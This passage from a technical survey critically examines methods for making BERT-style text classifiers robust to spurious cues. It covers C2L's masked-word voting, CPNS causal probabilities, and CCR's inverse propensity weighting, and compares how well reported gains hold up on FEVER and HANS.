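4. Replace the causal word with BERT's mask token, a marker for a missing word, to make the negative example $x^-$. Mask one of the other words instead to make the positive example $x^+$.

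As an illustration with invented replacements, suppose "Spielberg" ranks first in the Spielberg review and BERT proposes "Disney", "Hitchcock", "horror" and "short". The classifier labels all four versions positive, so "Spielberg" does not count as causal. "Wonderful" ranks next, and BERT proposes "great", "good", "bad" and "terrible". The classifier labels two of these versions positive and two negative, so "wonderful" counts as causal. The negative example is the review with a blank in place of "wonderful". The positive example might have a blank in place of "Spielberg", which leaves the review clearly favourable.

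The score that ranks the words is

$$s(w)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\frac{1}{n_{w,x}}\sum_{i:\,w_i=w}g_i,$$

where $D$ is the training set and $n_{w,x}$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in text $x$. The score averages over repeated uses within a text but adds across texts, so a common word can rank high just because it is common. Song and colleagues, whose later method also ranks words by gradients, divide by the word's total number of occurrences.

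BERT is bad at finding substitutes for a fully masked word, so the candidate word is only partly masked. BERT's input at that position is the average of the word's own embedding and the mask token's. The replacements therefore fit the sentence and are somewhat related to the original word.

### Why four votes

Earlier methods made one altered text and checked whether the classifier's label changed, so a single wrong prediction could determine the result. Choi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels "this movie is noisy" as positive. They chose to use four altered texts after experiments showed that with fewer, the classifier's mistakes affected the outcome too often.

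Suppose a word has no effect on the sentiment and the classifier mislabels each version 10% of the time, with independent mistakes. A test with one version wrongly identifies the word as causal 10% of the time. With four versions, the chance of exactly two mistakes is $6\times0.1^2\times0.9^2$, or about 5%.

But requiring an even split also rejects many causal words. If each replacement has a 50% chance of reversing the sentiment, the labels split two and two only 37.5% of the time. If all four replacements reverse it, all four labels agree and the word is rejected, even though it is strongly causal. C2L then moves on to a lower-ranked word, which is less likely to be causal.

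### The loss

SALAD later borrowed the form of C2L's contrastive loss. With C2L's margin of 1, it is

$$L_c=\max\big(0,\;1+d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)\big),$$

and the total loss is $L_{CE}+\lambda L_c$, where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on the original text. Suppose the review with "Spielberg" masked is at distance 0.4 from the original and the one with "wonderful" masked is at 0.9. The contrastive loss is then $1+0.4-0.9=0.5$.

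Choi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.7 for IMDb, 0.1 for SST-2 and 1.0 for FineFood, a collection of food reviews. They found that larger values worked better when the method had identified fewer causal words. At 0.7, the contrast in the example adds 0.35 to the loss. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is about 0.1, so most of the loss from this review comes from the contrast.

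The negative example teaches the classifier that "wonderful" matters, but the classifier still has to learn from the original labels that the word is favourable. Counterfactuals written by humans or machines teach it both things.

### Sentence pairs, neutral labels and cost

In NLI, BERT normally reads the premise and hypothesis together, which interferes with step 2, where it replaces the hidden word. Suppose the premise is "a soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "some men are playing a sport". If the method hides "playing" in the hypothesis, BERT will probably copy it from the premise, and the replacements will be too similar to the original to test anything. Choi and colleagues therefore show BERT only the sentence with the hidden word, then put the pair back together before counting the classifier's votes.

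Choi and colleagues also switch off the contrastive loss for neutral pairs. A neutral pair already resembles a text without its deciding word, so pushing the two apart would make little sense. About a third of the NLI training data therefore gets only ordinary training. The voting rule is also hard to apply to NLI, because four votes can't split evenly among three labels, and they illustrate the rule only for two labels.

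Finding the causal words takes 15 to 20 times as many BERT calls as ordinary training, though these calls skip the compute-heavy step of updating the model. On SST-2, the search added five hours. If each candidate word needs one call for the replacements and four for the votes, the method tests three or four per text on average.

### Results over three runs

Choi and colleagues trained BERT on the original IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' dataset, about 1,700 of each, and tested it on both the originals and the human edits. They repeated each experiment three times.

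On the revised IMDb reviews, C2L raised accuracy from 89.3 ± 2.0% to 92.6 ± 1.3%, and the two ranges just touch at 91.3%. On the revised NLI pairs, accuracy rose from 52.7 ± 2.3% to 54.5 ± 2.1%, a gain smaller than either spread. On the original NLI pairs, it fell from 77.4 ± 1.7% to 76.2 ± 1.7%, which is also within the variation between runs.

Even the IMDb gain looks small beside the differences between papers. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT, trained on the same 1,700 reviews, scored 82.2% on the edited reviews, 7 points below Choi and colleagues' baseline, so training settings can evidently affect the score more than C2L does. On NLI pairs with edited premises, C2L added 2.2 points to reach 43.1%, while including human edits in the training data had added 20 points.

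The cross-domain results are more consistent. In these tests BERT trains on one dataset and is tested on another. C2L improved all six combinations of IMDb, FineFood and SST-2, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. It also improved BERT trained on MNLI's telephone conversations, by 1.2 points on letters and 0.8 on face-to-face conversations. Three of the eight gains are larger than the two spreads combined:

- From FineFood to SST-2, accuracy rose from 74.4 ± 1.5% to 77.5 ± 0.2%.
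- From SST-2 to IMDb, it rose from 88.1 ± 0.8% to 89.6 ± 0.4%.
- From telephone to face-to-face conversations, it rose from 79.4 ± 0.1% to 80.2 ± 0.6%.

Eight gains out of eight would be unlikely by chance if they were independent, but they come from only four training sets.

The next table compares ways of choosing the negative example. The last column is the average over the eight cross-domain tests, calculated from the detailed results.

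| Negative example | Revised IMDb (%) | Revised NLI (%) | Cross-domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 89.3 ± 2.0 | 52.7 ± 2.3 | 82.7 |
| Another text with a different label | 90.4 ± 0.5 | 52.2 ± 0.7 | 82.8 |
| Mask the top-ranked word, no vote | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 53.2 ± 1.9 | 82.6 |
| Mask a word chosen by one vote | 90.9 ± 0.7 | 53.0 ± 1.8 | 83.4 |
| Mask a word matched in the training data | 91.1 ± 0.5 | 50.4 ± 1.3 | 83.2 |
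| Mask a word chosen by four votes (C2L) | 92.6 ± 1.3 | 54.5 ± 2.1 | 84.4 |

C2L's best-known result is a gain of 3.3 points on the human-edited reviews in revised IMDb, but masking the top-ranked word without any causal test gives 2.6 of those points. Using a single vote in the causal test does worse than skipping the test, and the lead of four votes over none is within the spread. The causal test therefore adds little to the gain.

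The test seems to matter more across domains. Without a vote, masking does no better than ordinary BERT on average. One vote adds 0.8 points, and four add another point. Four votes beat one in all eight tests, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, but the difference is larger than the two spreads combined only from FineFood to SST-2. The comparison also changes both the number of votes and the criterion, since one vote requires the label to flip and four require an even split.

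Choi and colleagues also varied the amount of IMDb training data. C2L did best with 25% or 50% of it, and the simpler method of masking the top-ranked word did best with 75%. They think the simpler method also exploits spurious words, which help on test reviews from the same source.

### Does the vote find causal words?

Choi and colleagues give three examples from SST-2 in which the gradient ranking and the vote disagree. In "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", the top-ranked word is "celebrity", but the vote selects "not". In the others, the vote selects "funny" over "taboo" and "unique" over "documentary". The vote's choice looks right in all three, but they don't report how often this happens. For Wang and Culotta's program, there are at least human judgments of 32 words.

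The main weakness is that the votes come from the biased classifier. Choi and colleagues describe the vote as an estimate of a treatment effect, meaning how much the word changes the label of this particular text, but it measures how much the word changes the classifier's prediction. If the classifier has learned to associate "Spielberg" and "Hitchcock" with praise but "Disney" and "horror" with criticism, replacing the director's name can easily give two positive and two negative votes. The method then treats "Spielberg" as causal, and the contrastive loss trains the classifier to depend on it more.

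Taking several votes averages out mistakes that differ from one version to the next, but it doesn't remove the effect of a learned association, which affects all the versions systematically. Choi and colleagues argue that the second BERT brings in words from outside the biased dataset. This makes the replacements more varied, but the biased classifier still labels them. Bae and colleagues make the same objection to methods that rely on gradients and fine-tuned classifiers.

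In C2L, a changed prediction could mean either that the correct label has changed or that the classifier was using a shortcut. A better test would hold the correct label fixed. Ravuru and Srivastava do this by having GPT-4o edit a suspected cue out of a text without changing the correct label. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label is the same. If the classifier's prediction still changes, the cue was influencing it improperly. In an audit of 100 edits that the checker had accepted, 94 had kept the correct label.

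This stricter test gives different results from simple correlation. In MNLI, the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis is strongly associated with contradiction (odds ratio 10), but neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on it. For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava had enough examples to test five word features on SST-2 and eight on IMDb, and found that BERT misused none of them. Removing the features changed its probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

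This makes it unclear what C2L corrects on these two datasets. The test used one training run and ten starting features per dataset, so it could easily have missed rarer cues such as a director's name. Still, C2L's better sentiment results alone are not evidence that it removed a shortcut.

### One word at a time

Changing one word often has little effect on the label when other words express the same opinion. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimated the average effect of a positive word on the label of Kindle reviews, grouped by how far the other positive words outnumbered the negative ones. The effect was 0.547 when the numbers were equal and 0.239 when there were three more positive words than negative. The effect of negative words followed the same pattern, falling in magnitude from 0.493 to 0.207.

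In the paper's example, "This movie is excellent and marvelous", the word "marvelous" will probably keep the review positive whatever replaces "excellent", so all four votes agree and "excellent" fails the test. "Marvelous" fails for the same reason. C2L then tests words such as "movie", and if one of them happens to split the vote, C2L masks it as the causal word.

Even if the vote picks "excellent", the review is still positive with that word masked, but the contrastive loss pushes it away from the original as if its sentiment had become unclear. This must happen often in long reviews, and it is why Song and colleagues use word groups.

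The replacements also cover only the most likely alternatives. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, prove a related limit for edits meant to make a classifier ignore a feature. Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful and should ignore whether the reviewer likes the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward. The rest are sarcastic and write in a positive tone about products they dislike and in a neutral tone about products they like.

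An editor who sees a positive review will assume it is sincere and write a negative version. But if the reviewer was being sarcastic, the opposite opinion would have produced a neutral review. No neutral version enters the training data, so nothing makes the classifier treat neutral reviews the same way. Mouli and colleagues suggest editing under every likely interpretation. Their theorem doesn't cover C2L's vote, but trying only four likely replacements leaves a similar gap, because a less likely word might have exposed the classifier's bias.

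### Cues that nobody has named

C2L needs no list of known biases, which is useful when developers don't have one, but nothing directs it at a bias they already know about. A positive example hides one word, so in a 200-word review any particular cue has about a 0.5% chance of being hidden.

Hiding one word does even less to counter the word-overlap bias, because a hypothesis that repeats eight words from its premise still repeats seven. The vote may correctly identify "not" as causal, but the contrastive loss then makes the classifier more sensitive to "not" whether it is real evidence or only a habit of the annotators.

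Choi and colleagues didn't test C2L on HANS or the hard subsets of MNLI. Bae and colleagues later tested it on the hard subsets. In that test, C2L did not help against hypothesis cues. A large RoBERTa trained on 1,700 SNLI pairs scored 73.3% and 74.0% on the two subsets after ordinary training, and 72.2% and 72.7% with C2L.

### C2L as a baseline

Later papers disagree about whether C2L beats ordinary training. Song and colleagues reran it on eight sentiment and four toxic-language datasets. For each training set, they averaged accuracy over four test sets, one from the same source as the training set. With BERT, C2L beat ordinary training for 11 of the 12 training sets, and the overall average rose from 80.6% to 82.3%. With RoBERTa-base, it did so for all 12, and the average rose from 81.7% to 84.7%.

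C2L also did slightly better with BERT than Wang and Culotta's antonyms, which averaged 81.9%. Song and colleagues attribute this to C2L not using reversed labels, since a badly chosen mask, unlike a bad antonym, doesn't go into the training data as a labelled example. Their own method averaged 83.9% and beat C2L for every training set.

Song and colleagues report no measure of spread for these results, and some of the baselines look unstable. For example, ordinary BERT trained on electronics reviews scored 75.4% on other electronics reviews but 83.9% on book reviews. They also chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on the test set from the same source as the training data, which is one of the four test sets in the average.

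Bae and colleagues, averaging over three seeds, found no such benefit with the large RoBERTa. C2L scored 87.1% on six sentiment tests, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training. It gained 0.8 points on the human-edited reviews but lost 4.2 on tweets. On four NLI tests, it scored 75.3%, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. In classifying sexist statements, C2L lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 37.7% on human-edited texts and from 81.0% to 77.9% on tweets from another source. Cross-domain accuracy, where Choi and colleagues had reported the most consistent gains, was nearly the same for the two methods, at 89.7% and 89.6%.

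All three papers tested transfer between FineFood and SST-2. The table shows accuracy after ordinary training and then with C2L.

| Experiment | FineFood to SST-2 (%) | SST-2 to FineFood (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, BERT | 74.4 → 77.5 | 81.3 → 84.3 |
| Song and colleagues, BERT | 70.6 → 74.0 | 81.0 → 81.6 |
| Song and colleagues, RoBERTa base | 75.0 → 81.8 | 79.7 → 86.8 |
| Bae and colleagues, RoBERTa large | 82.5 → 81.2 | 93.1 → 91.6 |

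C2L helped the smaller models and slightly hurt the large one, which was more accurate without C2L than the smaller models were with it. The papers split the data differently and used different training settings, so model size may not fully explain the difference. But the results are more consistent with C2L stabilizing weaker models than with C2L removing a bias from any model.

There is also some evidence that the contrast may help without any causal words. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Hwang and So, 2024) compared C2L's published score on the revised NLI pairs, 54.5 ± 2.1%, with that of a contrastive loss that, like PairCFR's, depends only on the labels. The label-based loss scored 54.1 ± 1.0%, and the paper's ordinary BERT scored 53.1 ± 2.2%. Hwang also co-authored *C2L*, so this is not a hostile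 comparison. However, a similar baseline in *C2L* itself had scored only 52.2 ± 0.7%, so the result isn't entirely settled.

Yang and colleagues got a clearer gain by writing new sentence pairs for all three labels, including neutral, which C2L leaves out. One of their two techniques copies a sentence to make an entailed pair and then changes a noun in the copy. If the sentence is "The musician is rehearsing for his upcoming concert", changing "musician" to "person" gives an entailed hypothesis, changing it to "guitarist" gives a neutral one, and changing it to "cowboy" gives a supposed contradiction. A musician can be a cowboy, so wrong labels are a problem here too. The other technique uses a language model to write new sentences.

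With these pairs and a contrastive loss, BERT scored 57.8 ± 0.6% on the revised NLI data, and its accuracy on matched MNLI rose from 52.1% to 60.1%. With the pairs but no contrastive loss, it scored 56.9% and 59.5% on the same two datasets, so most of the improvement came from the added examples rather than the loss.

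## Estimating which words cause a label

C2L's vote depends on how a classifier labels four altered texts. Cheng and colleagues, who measured how other opinion words dilute a word's effect, replaced the vote with two quantities from the theory of causation. For the word "excellent" in film reviews, they are:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a positive review containing "excellent" would have been negative without it.
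- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a negative review lacking "excellent" would have been positive with it.

Their method, CPNS, treats words that score high on these measures as causal and the others as spurious.

No review exists both with and without the word, so simple counting can't give either probability. Let $Y$ be 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, let $T$ be 1 if the word occurs, and let $X$ be the rest of the text. $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the labels that the text would have with and without the word. Then

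$$PN=P\big(Y(0)=0\mid T=1,Y=1,X\big),\qquad PS=P\big(Y(1)=1\mid T=0,Y=0,X\big).$$

Two assumptions make these estimable. Unconfoundedness means that, among texts that are otherwise the same, the presence of the word carries no information about $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$. Monotonicity means that a word never works in both directions. Adding "excellent" may turn a negative review positive or leave its label alone, but it never turns a positive review negative. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of a positive label with and without the word, then

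$$PN=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad PS=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Suppose 90 of 100 reviews containing "excellent" are positive, compared with 45 of 100 otherwise similar reviews without it. If the first 100 had lacked the word, about 45 would still have been positive. Under monotonicity, which means that adding the word never turns a positive review negative, these 45 are among the 90. The other 45 are positive because of the word, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 45/90, or 50%. Adding the word to the second 100 would turn 45 of the 55 negative reviews positive, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 45/55, or about 82%.

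Tian and Pearl (2013) derive the same formulas in *Probabilities of Causation* and also give bounds that hold without monotonicity. For these counts, PN could be from 50% to 61% and PS from 82% to 100%, so the assumption matters little here, but it matters a great deal for "not". Suppose half of 100 texts are positive and adding "not" reverses every label. Half are still positive, so $p_1=p_0$ and both formulas give zero, although the word changed every label. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that negation violates the monotonicity assumption.

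Both formulas divide the ordinary causal effect, $p_1-p_0$, by another quantity, which partly solves the dilution problem. If a review also contains "marvelous", $p_0$ might be 0.90 and $p_1$ 0.99. The effect and PN are then both only 0.09, but PS is 0.90. PS still shows that "excellent" is causal, while PN does no better than the effect itself.

### CPNS on sentiment

CPNS starts from an ordinary classifier and takes the words most strongly associated with each label. For each word, it estimates the label probabilities with and without the word, averages PN and PS over the training texts, and ranks the words by a weighted sum of the two. In tests of transfer from FineFood, accuracy was highest with equal weights and with the top 20% of words treated as causal.

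The classifier then trains with the loss

$$L=L_{CE}+\lambda\big[\mathrm{sim}(g(s),g(s\setminus W_c))-\mathrm{sim}(g(s),g(s\setminus W_{sp}))\big],$$

where $g(s)$ is the representation of text $s$, $W_c$ and $W_{sp}$ are the causal and spurious words, and sim is cosine similarity. Like C2L's loss, it pulls a text towards a copy without spurious words and pushes it away from a copy without causal words. The published formula has the two similarities the other way round, which would teach the classifier to ignore the causal words, but the paper's diagram shows the direction given here.

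Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on one of three datasets (FineFood, IMDb or SST-2) and tested them on the other two. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. The four baselines estimate each word's ordinary causal effect instead of PN and PS. One weights texts, one matches similar texts, one combines weighting with a model of the label, and one uses TarNet, a neural network that learns a balanced representation of texts with and without the word. TarNet was the best of the four on average. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six train-test pairs, calculated from the detailed results.

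| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7 | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| TarNet | 82.2 | 86.1 | 84.4 |
| CPNS | 83.1 | 86.9 | 85.3 |

CPNS beat ordinary training in all 18 comparisons and had the highest score in 14. It beat TarNet by less than a point on average. In a separate test, it ranked causal words above spurious ones more reliably than the baselines did. A language model produced the labels for this test, and people checked them.

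An advantage over the vote is harder to see. CPNS gained about 3 points on each of the two transfers that Choi and colleagues also tested with BERT, the same as C2L. The two papers' baselines are within half a point of each other on these tests, so the explicit probabilities seem to have added nothing there.

CPNS also improved accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, by as much as 3.1 points for BERT on SST-2. Shortcuts still work on that data, so removing them should not help there. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from the extra training objective, whichever words it uses.

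### Weighting examples by inverse propensity

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) applies causal reasoning to a classifier's internal features and to the weights of its training examples. Its method, CCR, first trains BERT with an added layer of 128 or 150 features and a penalty on correlations between them. It then retrains only the last layer, using a weighted loss.

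The weights come from a standard technique for data in which some groups are under-represented. Let $n_y$ be the number of examples with label $y$ and $n_{ys}$ the number that also have cue value $s$, out of $K$ possible values. If the cue carried no information about the label, each value could make up an equal share of every class, or $n_y/K$ examples. The weight that produces this balance is

$$w=\frac{n_y/K}{n_{ys}}=\frac{1}{K\,p(s\mid y)},\qquad L_{IPW}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\ell_i}{K\,p(s_i\mid y_i)},$$

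where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy on example $i$ and $N$ is the number of examples. The propensity $p(s\mid y)$ is the share of examples with label $y$ that have cue value $s$, and the weight is inversely proportional to it.

In the MNLI training data that Zhou and Zhu use, 1,521 of 68,897 entailed pairs contain a negation, so each of these gets a weight of 22.6. The other entailed pairs get 0.51. Contradictions with a negation are more common, at 11,158 of 68,656, and get a weight of 3.1. Weighting reduces the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation from 76% to a third, so negation no longer predicts the label. But a pair with a negation that is mislabelled as entailment now counts as much as 44 entailed pairs without one.

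These weights lead directly back to bias-only models. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{1}{p(s\mid y)}=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid s)}\cdot\frac{1}{p(s)}.$$

A bias-only model predicts the probability $p(y\mid s)$ from the cue. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) describes a method that uses $p(y)/p(y\mid s)$ alone as the weight. The remaining factor, $1/p(s)$, gives rare cue values more weight but is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect the correction for bias.

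With equally common labels, unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, training with either weight gives probabilities proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p_b(y)$, where $p_b$ is the bias-only model's prediction. The main model in a product of experts learns the same probabilities, so the causal derivation and the product lead to the same classifier in this ideal case. In practice they differ because the product gives every example the same weight in the loss, while inverse weights can make a few rare examples dominate training.

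### Are the older methods variants?

CCR's training data have no group labels (annotations of which cue each example contains), so Zhou and Zhu have to estimate the propensity. They split each class into the examples that the first-stage model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. They treat the correctly classified examples as having the usual cue and base their estimate on the size of each part.

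They show that two earlier methods fit the same formula with different guesses. Just Train Twice gives all misclassified examples one weight and all the others a lower one. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023), retrains the last layer on a held-out fifth of the training data. It weights each example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma\hat p}/n_y$, where $\hat p$ is the first-stage model's probability for the correct label, $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weight depends on $\hat p$, and $n_y$ is the number of examples with that label. The weight falls smoothly as the model becomes more confident in the correct label.

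This result is weaker than it sounds because any positive weight is the inverse of some number, so debiased focal loss would fit the formula too. The weighted loss is unbiased only if that number matches the real propensity.

A classifier's mistakes are a rough guide to which examples lack the cue. Suppose 900 of 1,000 examples in a class have the cue, and the first model misclassifies 5% of these and half of the 100 without it. Giving the misclassified and correctly classified examples equal total weight raises the share without the cue from 10% to only 29%, when it should be 50%. The estimate may fail if the first model makes few mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava left Just Train Twice out of their CivilComments tests because BERT's error rate there was only about 3%, too low for the method to converge.

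### Selecting features by counterfactuals

CCR's other component measures the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient. It sets each of the classifier's features to zero in turn and compares the outputs before and after. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, Tian and Pearl's lower bound for that feature is the difference, 0.3. The training loss includes the average negative logarithm of these bounds, so raising them lowers the loss.

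Zhou and Zhu's printed bound instead subtracts the probability of a wrong label after removing the feature, so a feature that changes nothing would score $0.9-0.1=0.8$. Even with the standard bound, the term probably does not select causal features. The logarithm rewards raising a bound from 0.01 to 0.02 as much as raising one from 0.3 to 0.6, which encourages the last layer to use every feature, including spurious ones. The comparison also shows what the classifier relies on rather than what determines the correct label, which was already the main weakness of C2L's vote.

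### Results on four tasks

Two of the four tasks are CivilComments, where the cues are identity terms, and MNLI, where the cue is negation. The other two have planted cues. In one, a language model rewrote most low-rated Yelp reviews in the style of Hemingway and most high-rated ones in the style of Shakespeare. In the other, the classifier predicts a reviewer's rating of a beer's palate, and each text also contains an irrelevant comment. Comments on appearance mostly accompany low ratings, and comments on aroma mostly accompany high ones.

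The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst-scoring group. Group-DRO and DFR both use group labels. Group-DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, and DFR retrains the last layer on balanced groups.

| Method | CivilComments | MNLI | Yelp | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6 / 57.4 | 82.4 / 67.9 | 92.0 / 85.0 | 95.4 / 90.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 91.1 / 69.3 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 92.1 / 85.8 | 95.5 / 90.0 |
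| AFR | 89.8 / 68.7 | 81.4 / 73.4 | 92.1 / 85.4 | 95.1 / 92.0 |
| CCR | 90.0 / 70.7 | 80.7 / 75.2 | 92.6 / 88.7 | 95.3 / 93.0 |
| Group-DRO | 88.9 / 69.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 | – | – |
| DFR | 87.2 / 70.1 | 82.1 / 74.7 | – | – |

CCR has the best worst-group accuracy of the methods without group labels on all four tasks, beating the next best by 1 to 3 points, and it roughly matches DFR. However, Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment with only one seed and took the competing results on CivilComments and MNLI from Qiu and colleagues.

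Tests of CCR's parts on the Yelp data give little support to the causal explanation. Discouraging correlations between features alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6%, more than the causal term alone (85.8%) or the weights alone (85.7%). All three together gave 88.7%. Replacing CCR's weights with AFR's gave 89.2% and with Just Train Twice's gave 88.3%, so the particular estimate of propensity hardly mattered.

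There is better evidence that CCR reduced reliance on the planted cue in the beer reviews. Zhou and Zhu ran SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, on 200 test examples. With CCR, the average contribution of the irrelevant comments was about an eighth of what it was with ordinary training, although it was already small with ordinary training.

### Unobserved confounding

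A confounder is something that affects both the presence of a word and the label. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews mentioning Spielberg are positive, compared with 50 of 100 others, only because people like Spielberg's films. Removing the name would change no labels, so the true PN is zero, but the formula gives $(0.8-0.5)/0.8$, or 37.5%. Tian and Pearl show that if confounding is possible, PN could be anywhere between 0 and 1 given only the counts, even with monotonicity. Finding the true value takes an experiment, such as deleting the name from a sample of reviews and having people label the edited reviews. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how partial knowledge of the causes can narrow the range.

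CPNS is meant to avoid the problem by comparing texts that differ only in the word. Such pairs are rare, so a model has to predict the missing cases from a representation of the rest of the text. If the representation leaves out what the reviewer thought of the film, the estimate still counts the effect of that opinion as an effect of the name. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) treats this as omitted variable bias, the error from leaving a relevant factor out of a statistical comparison.

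In CCR, an unobserved cue leads to wrong weights, and a better formula may not fix them. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to balance the groups in CelebA, a set of photographs in which gender predicts blond hair, but the network could not do this from only the first model's predictions and the correct labels. AFR's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 82%, while retraining the last layer with weights from the true groups reached 86%.

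### Words in combination

Treating words as separate causes is a reasonable approximation for "excellent", which nearly always makes a review more favourable. The approximation is hard to defend for NLI. Joshi and colleagues use the same two probabilities and define a word's spuriousness as one minus its PS. By this definition, "not" is highly spurious, although it is also necessary. They concede that almost any word is somewhat spurious in this sense, since context can change its effect.

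This limits what balancing the data can do. Joshi and colleagues trained a large RoBERTa on MNLI pairs with high word overlap, with all labels equally common so that overlap carried no information about the label. The model still did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailment. High-overlap pairs often depend on synonyms, such as "whole" and "entire", while low-overlap pairs can require knowledge of the world, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold. When the researchers repeated the test with "!!" as the cue, which has no bearing on the label, accuracy was about the same with and without it. Inverse propensity weights can therefore remove the link between negation and contradiction without teaching a classifier what negation does in each sentence.

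Adding PN and PS into one score, as CPNS does, also hides which words are necessary and which are sufficient. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measures both for the three features that current language models cited as reasons for their answers. When the models recommended an advisor, the average correlation between the rankings by necessity and by sufficiency was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

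CCR's features come from BERT's encoding of the whole text, so one of them could represent "not good" as a unit. But setting such a feature to zero doesn't correspond to any particular edit of the text, so a person can't check whether the feature was a cause by labeling an edited sentence.

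## Whether the gains survive repetition and inspection

Most of the gains described so far come from the papers that introduced the methods. The product of experts is the main exception, because many groups have implemented it and tested it on the same datasets. They agree that it helps but disagree on how much.

### Fact verification

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a gain of 9.8 points from the product on FEVER-Symmetric, Mendelson and Belinkov report 5.9, and Utama and colleagues report 3.8. All three used BERT as the main model and a bias-only model that read only the claim. The table adds results from Xiong and colleagues. Its last column shows the change in accuracy on FEVER's own development data.

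| Source | Test version | Ordinary (%) | Product (%) | Gain | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | not stated | 56.5 | 66.3 | 9.8 | +0.5 |
| Mendelson and Belinkov | not stated | 56.0 ± 2.0 | 61.9 ± 1.6 | 5.9 | – |
| Xiong and colleagues | first | 56.5 | 62.0 | 5.5 | −3.1 |
| Utama and colleagues | first | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 3.8 | −2.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues | second | 63.9 | 65.9 | 2.0 | −3.1 |
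| Utama and colleagues | second | 64.4 ± 0.6 | 65.5 ± 0.7 | 1.1 | −2.5 |

On the second version of the test, ordinary BERT scores about 7 points higher than on the first, and the product adds only 1 or 2 points. The two papers that don't name a version have baselines of 56.5% and 56.0%, which match the first version, so different versions probably don't explain the gap between 9.8 and 3.8.

A lucky run may explain part of the difference. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give no standard deviation for this test. Their four scores with BERT are 56.49%, 57.60%, 64.02% and 66.25%, which correspond to 405, 413, 459 and 475 correct answers out of 717. Averages over several runs would rarely all be whole numbers of correct answers, so these are probably single runs. Mendelson and Belinkov came closest to repeating the experiment, since they also trained the two models together and used the same learning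 rate. They averaged 61.9% over five seeds, 2.7 standard deviations below 66.25%. Luck alone would seldom produce such a large gap. Belinkov is an author of both papers, so the repetition was not fully independent.

The 717 pairs are three quarters of the 956 in the full set. If the missing quarter is the original pair from each group of four, each original claim occurs only with the opposite of its FEVER label, so the labels no longer balance exactly. If the claim cue were perfectly reliable in FEVER, a classifier that followed it without reading the evidence would score 33% on these 717 pairs, and one that had learned to reverse it would score 67%. Part of a gain on such a test could therefore come from over-correction.

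The gains of 3.8 and 5.9 points each have a standard error of about 1 point, so they are consistent with each other. Together with Xiong and colleagues' result, they suggest a gain of about 5 points on the first version.

Schuster and colleagues' remedy has held up just as well. It weights the training claims so that short phrases in them no longer predict the label. Schuster and colleagues reported 61.6%. When Utama and colleagues reran the method, it scored 61.7% on the first version and 66.5% on the second, and accuracy on FEVER fell by only 0.3 points. The product did no better on either version and lowered FEVER accuracy more.

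Confidence regularization gained 2.6 points on the first version in Utama and colleagues' paper, but only 0.2 in Mendelson and Belinkov's. The second experiment was not an exact repetition, because it replaced the claim-only model with a BERT trained on 500 examples.

### HANS and longer training

More groups have tested the product on HANS. The table shows overall accuracy. The figures for He and colleagues are for DRiFt with the handcrafted bias-only model, calculated from their F1 scores.

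| Source | Ordinary (%) | Product (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 51.6 | 68.7 | 17.1 |
| Clark and colleagues | 62.4 | 67.9 | 5.5 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9 | 66.3 | 4.4 |
| Utama and colleagues | 61.1 | 69.2 | 8.1 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 61.2 | 68.1 | 6.9 |
| Korakakis and colleagues | 62.4 | 69.7 | 7.3 |
| Alavi | 59.0 | 69.8 | 10.8 |

All seven implementations of the product end up between 66% and 70%. DRiFt gains by far the most because it starts from a much lower baseline than the others.

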